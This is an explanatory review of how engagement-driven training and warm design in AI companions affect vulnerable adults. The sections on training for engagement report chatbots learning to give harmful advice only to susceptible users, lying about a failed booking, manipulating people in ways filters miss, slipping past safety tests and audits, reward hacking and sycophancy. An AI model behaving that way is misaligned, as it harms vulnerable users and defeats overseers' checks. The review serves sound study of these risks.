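# Persuasive and engagement-optimised design in AI companions and its influence on vulnerable adults

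## What AI companions are and which adults may be vulnerable to them

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Some companies sell apps built for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and many users of these apps come to regard a chatbot character as a friend, partner or confidant. Other people form similar relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

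Researchers define AI companions differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define them as chatbots that developers design to engage users emotionally, often in an intimate social role. They add that people sometimes form a relationship with an ordinary assistant unintentionally while using it for work. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, include any AI system that provides companionship to a human, whatever its designer's purpose. The wider definition seems better for considering vulnerable adults, because someone who leans on ChatGPT every night is exposed to how it behaves, regardless of what its maker intended. But it covers products with quite different features, so a finding about a companion app may not hold for an assistant.

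Conversations with AI companions are often unremarkable. For example, a woman might write at eleven at night that she has argued with her sister and can't sleep. The companion might reply that this sounds painful, bring up the birthday her sister forgot last month, ask what she wishes she had said, and close with "I'm here to listen and support you." Even this short reply contains warmth, a stored memory, a question that invites another message and a promise to be available. The example is invented, but participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that deepened their users' reliance, reported hearing those closing words.

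### How many adults use them, and for what

The broadest recent count for the United States comes from a May 2026 Elon University survey. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, report that 27% of 4,031 internet-using adults had used a chatbot for at least one social, emotional or personal purpose in the previous six months. Their more detailed figures cover only the 1,000 "companion users" who completed the full questionnaire, so they are shares of the 27%, though news reports can easily present them as shares of the whole country. Multiplying them by 0.27 gives a rough share of all internet-using adults.

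| Answer | Share of companion users | Rough share of internet-using adults |
|---|---|---|
| Consider AI a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Tell AI things they would not tell other people | 39% | 11% |
| Have used AI to explore health or lifestyle questions | 67% | 18% |
| Have used AI to explore financial questions | 41% | 11% |
| Have used AI to explore family matters | 31% | 8% |
| Have used AI when lonely, in the past six months | 20% | 5% |

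Using a chatbot for amusement was enough to count as a companion user. Of the companion users, 66% had done so, and 45% described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys with narrower questions, in which 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The 4% is close to the 5% in the table's last row, and either figure is a better guess than 27% at how many adults seek company from a chatbot.

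The rows on health, money and family need similar care. Rainie and Husser asked whether people had ever used AI to help them explore such matters, such as an investment, a large purchase or whether to have children. People who said yes had raised the subject with a chatbot, but its answer may not have changed what they did.

Most of this use takes place on general-purpose assistants. Of the companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, but only 1% named Character.AI as the chatbot they used most. (Replika was not a listed answer.) Research on companion apps therefore covers the products designed most directly for relationships, but only a minority of the people who have a relationship with a chatbot.

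### Persuasion, manipulation, engagement and attachment

Writers in this field often don't distinguish clearly between persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does. It can work by giving reasons. For example, a companion might explain why stopping a medicine abruptly is risky, and the user can check that explanation and perhaps reject it. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only when the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people judge, often covertly, so that they never properly weigh the matter.

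"Manipulation" here means influence that exploits a weakness or bypasses judgement, whether or not anyone intended it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* refers to "deliberately" subverting honesty and autonomy, but a language model can produce a guilt-inducing message that no engineer wrote or wanted. If manipulation requires someone to plan it, it is hard to say who manipulated the user in such a case. How the message works also matters more to the person who receives it than the motive behind it.

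Engagement is use, measured by messages sent, minutes spent and days on which the user returns. Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from a particular figure and suffers at its loss. Neither implies manipulation. A man might play out a detective story with a companion character for an hour every evening, knowing that it is software, enjoying the plot and stopping when he wants to sleep. He is highly engaged but not manipulated. If the character instead answered his "good night" by saying it would be miserable without him, and he stayed ten more minutes out of guilt, those minutes would look like any others in the company's usage data. Something similar happened to a participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, whose companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love.

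Knox and colleagues distinguish serving what a person wants now from serving what that person wants on reflection. Their example is handing a cigarette to a smoker who craves one but also wants to quit. A companion that chats pleasantly at three in the morning with someone who is trying to sleep more does much the same. It does not lie or apply pressure, so "manipulation" seems the wrong word, but the user may still reasonably complain.

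### Vulnerability as a matter of layers

Everyone is open to influence to some degree. Research ethics and consumer protection have traditionally identified more vulnerable people by group: children, older people, people with psychiatric diagnoses and people with disabilities. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on such lists for chatbots. They draw on the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who proposed that vulnerability has layers. In her account, a person is vulnerable to something in particular under certain conditions, and the layers come and go as those conditions change.

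Xu and colleagues attribute the risk to a combination of the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, the pattern the relationship is taking, and the product's memory, constant availability and commercial incentives. One of their examples is a 78-year-old who lives alone, manages heart failure and is grieving a spouse. This user is old, ill and isolated, so it is unclear from a list of vulnerable groups which group's rule should apply. A layered analysis considers each source of exposure separately. If a daughter moves in, or the app stops presenting itself as the only one who understands, the risk falls, although the user's age and diagnosis stay the same.

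Researchers can use the same approach to grade real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can weaken people's control over their own lives, rates how vulnerable a user is at present. It gives a score of zero to an example user who had a bad car accident three years ago and still gets anxious on highways, but has improved a great deal with a therapist.

A companion product can also add to a user's vulnerability. Philosophers call vulnerability "pathogenic" when a response that should reduce it creates or worsens it. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) applies the term to companion providers, whose design choices partly produce the user's vulnerability. Its example is a 2023 update to a companion product. After users had confided intimate details over months, the provider changed the policies that governed those disclosures,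 and users could not contest the change within the conversation.

*Beyond Her* (2026) grouped users of role-play companions by their level of internalising problems, meaning distress turned inward, as in anxiety and depression. During use, the more vulnerable groups' emotions swung more widely and stayed lower than the healthy group's. This supports treating users differently from one another, but it is weak evidence that the companion caused the difference, since people who start out more distressed would probably feel worse with or without the app.

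### The objection to protecting people by group

Disability-rights advocates have long objected to inferring incapacity from a diagnosis. A rule barring people with bipolar disorder from romantic chatbots, for example, would take away a choice that other adults keep, whether or not a given person needs the protection. Xu and colleagues give several reasons for resisting such rules. Labelling people as fragile stigmatises them and lets institutions override their own accounts of what would help. It also treats disability as a deficit and locates the problem in the person, when the problem may be how a product behaves. Group rules also restrict people who face no particular risk and overlook vulnerable people outside the listed groups, such as a man whose marriage ended last week.

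Risk may still differ between groups, and Xu and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They would let group membership raise a system's initial caution but not determine its response, and they consider it indispensable for protecting minors. Their alternative also has a drawback for adults, because a system must look for signs of a situation in what people write, and many users would dislike that. They answer that a system should infer only what its reply requires and drop the assessment when the situation ends. They also want systems to detect a forming attachment early and intervene gently, even if the user sees no problem. An adult who values the relationship could fairly call that paternalistic too.

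### Distress, isolation and neurodivergence

Three distinct routes to vulnerability matter most for adult users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's summary report on the Elon survey, includes written answers that illustrate each one.

People in distress are less able to cope with a bad reply. Xu and colleagues describe how endless reassurance can briefly calm anxiety but, with repetition, strengthen the need for more. One respondent with bipolar II disorder and an anxiety disorder tells a chatbot about problems "up to and including suicide", but doesn't tell family, to spare them worry, or a therapist, for fear of forced inpatient treatment. Bengio and colleagues cite platform data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with a crisis such as psychosis or mania.

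Isolated adults have fewer sources of comfort and fewer people who might question what a chatbot says. "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions," one respondent wrote, adding that AI fills their social needs. In the survey, 44% of companion users with two or fewer close relationships considered AI a friend, compared with 23% of those with six or more. This comparison cannot show whether isolation leads people to use chatbots or results from using them. Earlier research summarised in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) suggests that companions can relieve loneliness in the moment, but that heavy and dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for people who already lack support.

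Neurodivergence means having a neurological profile, such as autism or ADHD, that differs from what others treat as typical. It is distinct from an episode of illness or a lack of company. One autistic respondent uses AI as an aid to dealing with other people, "to translate conversations and plan my responses", and nothing in the answer suggests impaired judgement. Evidence beyond a diagnosis is needed to establish whether some neurodivergent adults are also more open to harmful influence.

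An adult can be vulnerable for more than one reason. Illness may isolate someone who then becomes depressed, and an autistic adult who hides the diagnosis at work may be both lonely and worn out. The Elon survey cannot show how often these vulnerabilities overlap, because its tables break the answers down by age, income and number of close relationships but not by mental health or neurotype.

### From design to harm or benefit

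Worries about companion design usually rest on a four-step causal argument. A company makes a design choice, such as a warmer tone or a longer memory. That choice leads users to become attached or to stay longer. Attachment or longer use gives the chatbot more influence over what they believe and do. That influence then harms or benefits them. For example, a lonely man who trusts his companion may drop his friends because of it, or may take its suggestion and ring his brother.

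Each step from a companion's design to attachment, influence and harm needs its own evidence. An experiment that randomly assigns people to a warmer or a cooler chatbot can show that warmth increases attachment, but not whether attached users follow the chatbot's advice more often or are worse off for following it. Knox and colleagues count something as harm only if people end up worse off overall than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Few studies can make that comparison, and Knox and colleagues present the causal links in their account as hypotheses to test. Steps can also be skipped or reversed. A chatbot may reinforce a false belief in a user who feels no bond with it, and Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use.

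Nguyen and colleagues found signs of emotional overreliance far more often than observable harm in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. Signs of overreliance, such as trouble disengaging or deferring to the chatbot on important judgements, appeared in 63.2% of the conversations. Observable harm appeared in 10.5%, or about 12. The true rate of harm could be higher, because a transcript does not record a neglected friendship or lost sleep unless the user mentions it. The donors were volunteers from a general adult sample, and the original researchers had not recruited them for distress, isolation or neurodivergence. In adults who face those conditions, reliance may lead to harm more readily, or the benefits may be larger. Finding out would require studying those adults directly.

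## How training for engagement can produce manipulation and target susceptible users

Few choices a company makes in designing an AI companion matter more than which replies it rewards in training. It can pay people to compare replies. It can also use signals from its own users, such as whether they keep writing, tap a heart or a thumbs-up, or come back the next day. The company can collect millions of these signals at almost no cost, but training on them rewards any reply that produces them, whether it was useful, funny, flattering or upsetting.

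### How Chai Research trained for longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually full public account of engagement optimisation in a companion product. It explains how Chai Research made its chatbot hold people's attention. The company runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The models were tiny by today's standards, but the method is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

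Chai fine-tuned GPT-J, an existing language model, by training it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had led to bland replies.

It then needed a way to score replies without paying anyone to read them. Chai took 50 million partial conversations from the app and labelled each chatbot response automatically, according to what the user did next. Under its main rule, a response counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least K more messages. In a conversation of L turns, L − i user messages come after response i, so the rule is:

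label of response i = 1 if L − i ≥ K, and 0 otherwise.

In a ten-turn chat with K set to 3, response 7 gets a 1 because the user sends three more messages after it, the eighth, ninth and tenth. Only two messages come after response 8. Responses 1 to 7 are therefore positive examples, and responses 8 to 10 are negative.

A second, smaller model, the reward model, learned to predict these labels. Given the conversation so far and a possible reply, it estimated the probability that the reply would count as engaging. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each user message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling (N is the number of candidates), did not change the chatbot itself.

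Chai judged the results by mean conversation length (the average number of user messages per conversation) and retention on day X (the share of new users who chat on the Xth day after their first conversation). Retention is closer to what a business wants, but measuring it at day 30 takes a month, so Chai used conversation length as a quick first test.

In A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, the reward model raised conversation length by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. These increases are relative, so a 30% rise in retention could mean, for example, that 13 of every 100 new users are chatting on day 30 instead of 10. Most of the experiments showed smaller gains in conversation length, such as 51% for a reward model trained on 12 million responses.

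A month-long test compared three kinds of label. Users of Chai's app can press a button to get a different reply, and the second kind of label marked any response replaced this way as a failure.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
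| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most also improved retention least, though the difference between the last two retention figures is within the margin of error. So "engagement" covers at least two things that don't always increase together, and a company that optimises the length of each chat may not give people much more reason to return the next month.

### What an engagement signal cannot distinguish

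Chai's labels, like other usage data, don't record why someone kept writing, so a reward model trained on them can't distinguish enjoyment from guilt or compulsion.

Chai's rule also penalises any reply that ends a conversation well. Suppose a companion tells a woman at one in the morning that her worry can wait until tomorrow, and she puts down the phone and sleeps. That reply gets a 0, while one that made her more worried, so that she wrote three more times, would get a 1. Accidents like a flat battery probably average out across millions of conversations, but this bias does not, because it always favours replies that keep the user writing. It would presumably most affect people who find it hard to stop, but Irvine and colleagues did not report results for distressed or isolated users, or measure anyone's sleep, mood or regret.

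Training on a different signal can produce quite different behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI assistant on "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Its engineers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined that score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

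The model's replies became more cheerful, and it also said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart as they sign off, so the word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of the most heavily trained version's replies, up from 0.7%. That version also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in a few conversations it said goodbye repeatedly. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce something that merely accompanies the reward. Training on user feedback therefore doesn't always produce a chatbot that pushes people to keep talking, because the result depends on when and why they give feedback.

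Training for hearts also lowered the helpfulness score by 4% in the moderately trained version and 16% in the heavily trained one, and safety scores slipped. The heart-predicting model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, since people seldom give hearts to a chatbot that says no. Filtering the data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety score to compensate. A chatbot should sometimes say no, especially when a person in distress asks for something dangerous, but Han and colleagues did not study such users separately.

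### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Chai's filter could only choose among replies its chatbot already wrote. Training the chatbot itself can bring out behaviour it almost never showed before. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how bad that behaviour could become. Other language models simulated the users, because repeatedly releasing the trained chatbots to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

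The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios. In each round of training, the chatbot held many conversations, and a simulated user rated them from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second, and the updated chatbot was used in the next round.

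The setting most relevant to companions is called therapy-talk. Each simulated user has a short written background, including age, job, history and character traits, and tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence. In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user gave high ratings to replies that supported the temptation, and within a few rounds the chatbot was giving such replies. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

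A model predictably learns to indulge people if everyone rewards indulgence. In the second version, only some users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win a good rating from them, while the rest preferred honest advice. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and to give harmful encouragement almost only to them.

Two conversations with a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users illustrate the difference. They are identical except for the notes about the user, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days, can barely stay awake at work and has some of the drug left in his car. When the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it tells him to take a small amount. When they describe him as willing to look at what his addiction has done to his family, it urges him not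 to relapse.

Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before it answered. In this reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts of the case. The researchers caution that this text may not reflect how the model reaches an answer, but the finding suggests that a developer who looked for openly malicious reasoning would often find none.

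"Gameable" describes how a person rates replies. It is not a diagnosis, and it only loosely matches the category of vulnerable adults. A depressed man may give empty flattery a low rating, while a contented, socially connected man may rate it highly. The link to vulnerability is an inference. Someone who craves a drink, or who has nobody else to approve of a plan, may be more likely to rate a bad reply highly in that moment.

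### Why targeting a small minority pays

Some invented numbers explain why training can find such a small group. Suppose that 98% of users rate honest advice at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 2% rate it at 0.3, but they rate indulgence at 0.9. A chatbot that is honest with everyone earns an average of

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790.

If it stays honest with the majority and indulges only the 2%, it earns

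0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802.

Indulging everybody would be a poor strategy, because the average rating drops to 0.410 if the majority rate indulgence at 0.4. A chatbot scores highest by treating the two groups differently, and this can happen without anyone at the company wanting it or even knowing that the second group exists.

Even a gain of 0.012 in the average rating can shape the chatbot's behaviour, because training uses the ratings of individual conversations. In conversations with the 2% of users who are gameable, the rating triples from 0.3 to 0.9. The selection rule that Williams and colleagues used probably strengthened this effect. Honest replies to gameable users would tend to fall in the worst-rated sixteenth of conversations, about 6%, and training would push the chatbot away from such replies.

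Targeting depends on the chatbot being able to tell susceptible users from the majority. With the same invented numbers, the gain disappears once the chatbot wrongly indulges about 3% of the majority, because each mistake subtracts 0.4. A chatbot that knows little about its users would therefore do better to stay honest. A companion that someone has confided in for months is much better placed to judge whether that person is susceptible.

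### Safety training, filtering and audits

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked less well than they expected. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. In therapy-talk, this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

The second approach was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot trained on them. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best, and in one setting it backfired. In that setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users gave poor ratings when told of the failure. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of the trip, for example by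 raising doubts about the weather. GPT-4o-mini detected the lies more easily than this subtler manipulation. Even in therapy-talk, where the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language missed most of this behaviour. The trained models' scores often barely changed, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. A general test contains nothing that would identify a gameable user, so the chatbot gives it the same decent answers that it gives most people. Adding safety data improved the scores without eliminating the behaviour in therapy-talk, which is arguably worse than having no effect because the better scores could hide the problem.

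An audit of real conversations has a similar weakness. If 2% of users get harmful advice and an auditor picks 50 users at random, there is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that the sample includes none of those harmed. The auditor would need 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one, and might still mistake that one bad conversation for an ordinary error. A better audit would deliberately sample people who have disclosed a craving, a crisis or a lack of other support, and compare the replies they received with those sent to similar users who have not.

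### How realistic the simulation is

The result comes entirely from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are artificial. They aimed to show that targeting can emerge and did not estimate how often it does, so their numbers don't show what share of real companion users receive harmful advice.

The notes on gameable users described them as gullible or overdependent, which came close to telling the chatbot whom to exploit. To test whether this explained the targeting, the researchers replaced those traits with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot still learned to target the gameable users, and did so faster than before. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. In another test, both groups sent the same opening message, and the chatbot could tell them apart only from how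 the conversation went. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. However, half of the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, which made the pattern far easier to learn than when only 2% were.

The experiment also used small models. Llama-3-8B was small even in 2024. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are still far smaller than the systems most people now use. Larger models might resist this kind of training better, or they might be better at working out whom to target, and the experiment doesn't show which is more likely. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to be informative.

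*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence on whether real people reward harmful replies, based on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Claude sometimes reinforced a distorted belief, made a moral judgement on the user's behalf or scripted a personal decision. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did those in which the user seemed to have already adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where people had acted on the chatbot's advice, often because they had come to regret it, so users apparently mark down the harm they notice. The results cover everyone who chose to leave a rating, with no separate figures for vulnerable users, and they cannot show how the same people would have rated a better reply.

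The same paper also contains evidence against the most pessimistic reading. Its researchers used a standard preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose the best of up to 32 candidate replies to prompts designed to elicit problematic replies. The share of disempowering replies changed little. A well-rounded reward signal does not seem to encourage this behaviour the way user approval alone might, but it does not do much to reduce it either.

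Studies with human participants are consistent with the simulations, though none replicates them. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people grading them. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, advisers built on GPT-4o with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which tested people in the US, the UK and India on policy, finance and health questions, found that how often a model attempted manipulation did not reliably predict how successful it was.

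Much newer models can exploit a person's vulnerability when they are told to promote something. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as a company's customer assistant, with secret instructions to promote an option they would not otherwise recommend. The customers, again invented, sent matched messages, such as one saying that money was extremely tight and one saying that it was no issue. Twelve of the models exploited the customer's distress or financial strain. Across the nine open models, mentioning anxiety raised the share of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points over the calm version of the message, and mentioning money trouble raised it by 10.4 points.

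These assistants exploited customers who had nobody to talk to as often as they exploited other customers. When they did exploit a customer's isolation, their most common tactic was to present themselves as the one the customer could rely on, which is uncomfortably close to what a companion might say. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can evidently build models that resist such instructions. Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to spot exploitation from the conversation alone, but the detectors missed more of it when the customer was vulnerable. The researchers suggest that comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words.

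This experiment tested the effect of instructions, whereas Williams and colleagues tested the effect of training. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that a modern companion trained on raw approval could learn to target susceptible users. Neither tested this directly, which would require training a model on feedback from real adults in distress and then comparing how it treated them with how it treated everyone else.

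Williams and colleagues also note that, when they wrote, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people towards serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. They thought published screenshots from Chai looked consistent with their results and could reflect its engagement training. This hypothesis concerns only a handful of cases, and companion apps attract more people in distress than most software does, which could explain the pattern equally well.

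### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, one of the most widely used chatbots in the world. The update made the model sycophantic, and user feedback contributed to the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

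OpenAI attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to the combined effect of several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers. It adds that stored memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback, which can overstate how much people will like something later.

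OpenAI's review process resembled the tests that Williams and colleagues found inadequate. The automated evaluations mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the evaluation and user-test results.

User ratings probably helped to produce harmful behaviour in a deployed update to ChatGPT, as OpenAI itself acknowledges. The case does not demonstrate targeting of susceptible users, because the update made the model more sycophantic in general, several changes arrived at once, and OpenAI published no comparison between vulnerable users and others. The trouble also began before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated New York Times investigation,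 reports that company leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

### Why companies use these signals

Companies have strong and mostly innocent commercial reasons to train on engagement signals. Paid annotators are slow and expensive, while users give feedback for free and know their own preferences better than an annotator following guidelines does. Irvine and colleagues state that commercial operators will often aim to optimise retention. A companion app that people abandon after two days makes little money and can't do much to relieve their loneliness.

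OpenAI defends its own use of such measures on similar grounds. In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, another copy of the investigation, a spokesperson describes the aim as "healthy engagement" and says that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. This argument is fair for a spreadsheet or a search engine but weaker for a product that people use for comfort, since they may return because it helped or because they can no longer calm themselves without it.

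Engagement figures can shape a product even if the company never trains on them, because managers also use them to decide which version to release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates became key measures of ChatGPT's success. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had raised concerns about the spring 2025 model, but according to the investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, A/B test results outweighed them because users kept coming back. Han and colleagues recommend a milder form of this practice, using the heart-predicting model alongside safety and accuracy checks to help decide whether a new version is fit for release.

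Developers who repeatedly release the version that scores best are doing a slow form of best-of-N sampling, with whole chatbots as the candidates. This can favour the same behaviour as training would, including behaviour that only a few users see. After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

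## How emotional warmth changes attachment over time

OpenAI admitted that short-term feedback can overstate how much people will like a chatbot later, and a chatbot that seems to care about its user makes its best impression early. To study what happens after that, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (December 2025) ran a randomised trial in which UK adults talked every weekday for four weeks to chatbots that differed in how much they tried to form a bond.

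In this trial, warmth means relationship-seeking behaviour. A warm chatbot expresses emotion, talks about itself and acts as though it has a personal stake in the user's life, while a cool one behaves more like a tool.

### An adjustable dial for warmth

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer. It pushes the model's replies in a chosen direction without retraining the model or giving it instructions. If h stands for the activations and v for the steering vector, the model carries on from

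h + λv,

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the push. At zero the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it less so.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had other language models write roughly 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's 2024 open model, and used five settings in the trial (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1).

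The study steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm or cool, because users can override such instructions in conversation. When simulated users asked for a close friend or for something more like a tool, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, so participants could not easily undo the setting they had been assigned.

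Steering changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of settings, but people assigned a warm chatbot probably also got a more agreeable one, so the trial cannot show how much of their attachment came from being agreed with.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

The main study began with 2,028 adults from an online research panel, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and race. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's warmth, whether participants discussed their emotional and personal lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Dropout was low for a month-long study, with 1,820 people reaching the final session. A separate group of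 1,506 had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

The main comparison is between the two warm settings (+0.5 and +1) and the two cool ones (−0.5 and −1). Most outcomes are ratings from 0 to 100, but the health measures are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

| Outcome | Warm settings compared with cool settings |
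|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 11 points higher at first, 4 points higher by the end |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 points higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.83 points higher |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | 14.48 points higher |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | 4.93 points higher |
| Pleasantness of mood just after a conversation | 2.53 points higher |
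| Emotional health after a month | No difference (0.00 SD) |
| Social health after a month | No detectable difference (0.04 SD) |

People at first found the warm chatbot more engaging than the cool one, but most of that difference disappeared, partly because people grew to like the cool one. The warm chatbot's users were still sadder when each week's conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session group, warmth had no detectable effect on this a month later, which suggests that repeated contact matters. A difference of 6 points out of 100 is modest, though, and on average people saw even the warm chatbot as more of a tool than a friend.

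Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people find extravagant emotion from software off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and recent ones averaged about +0.3 on the same scale. Ordinary assistants were thus already close to the setting that produced the most attachment, and a rule against only the most extreme displays of affection would still allow that setting.

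Since people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that their chatbot's server would shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent the extra time unpaid. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and they reported far more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

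The goodbye test only partly supports the attachment findings. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth but also fairly common at the coolest setting, and the overall difference between warm and cool chatbots was not statistically significant. Curt replies to a farewell evidently put some people off. At the coolest setting, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

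### A better mood but no better health

Conversations with a warm chatbot slightly improved people's mood, but the improvement shrank by 0.12 points per session, or roughly 2 points over the month. The conversations did not improve the broader measures of health, which combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection.

This is stronger evidence than a null result from a small study. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so any average benefit or harm is probably very small. Some people could still have benefited while others were harmed, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Ten minutes a day for a month is also light use compared with talking to a companion for hours every night.

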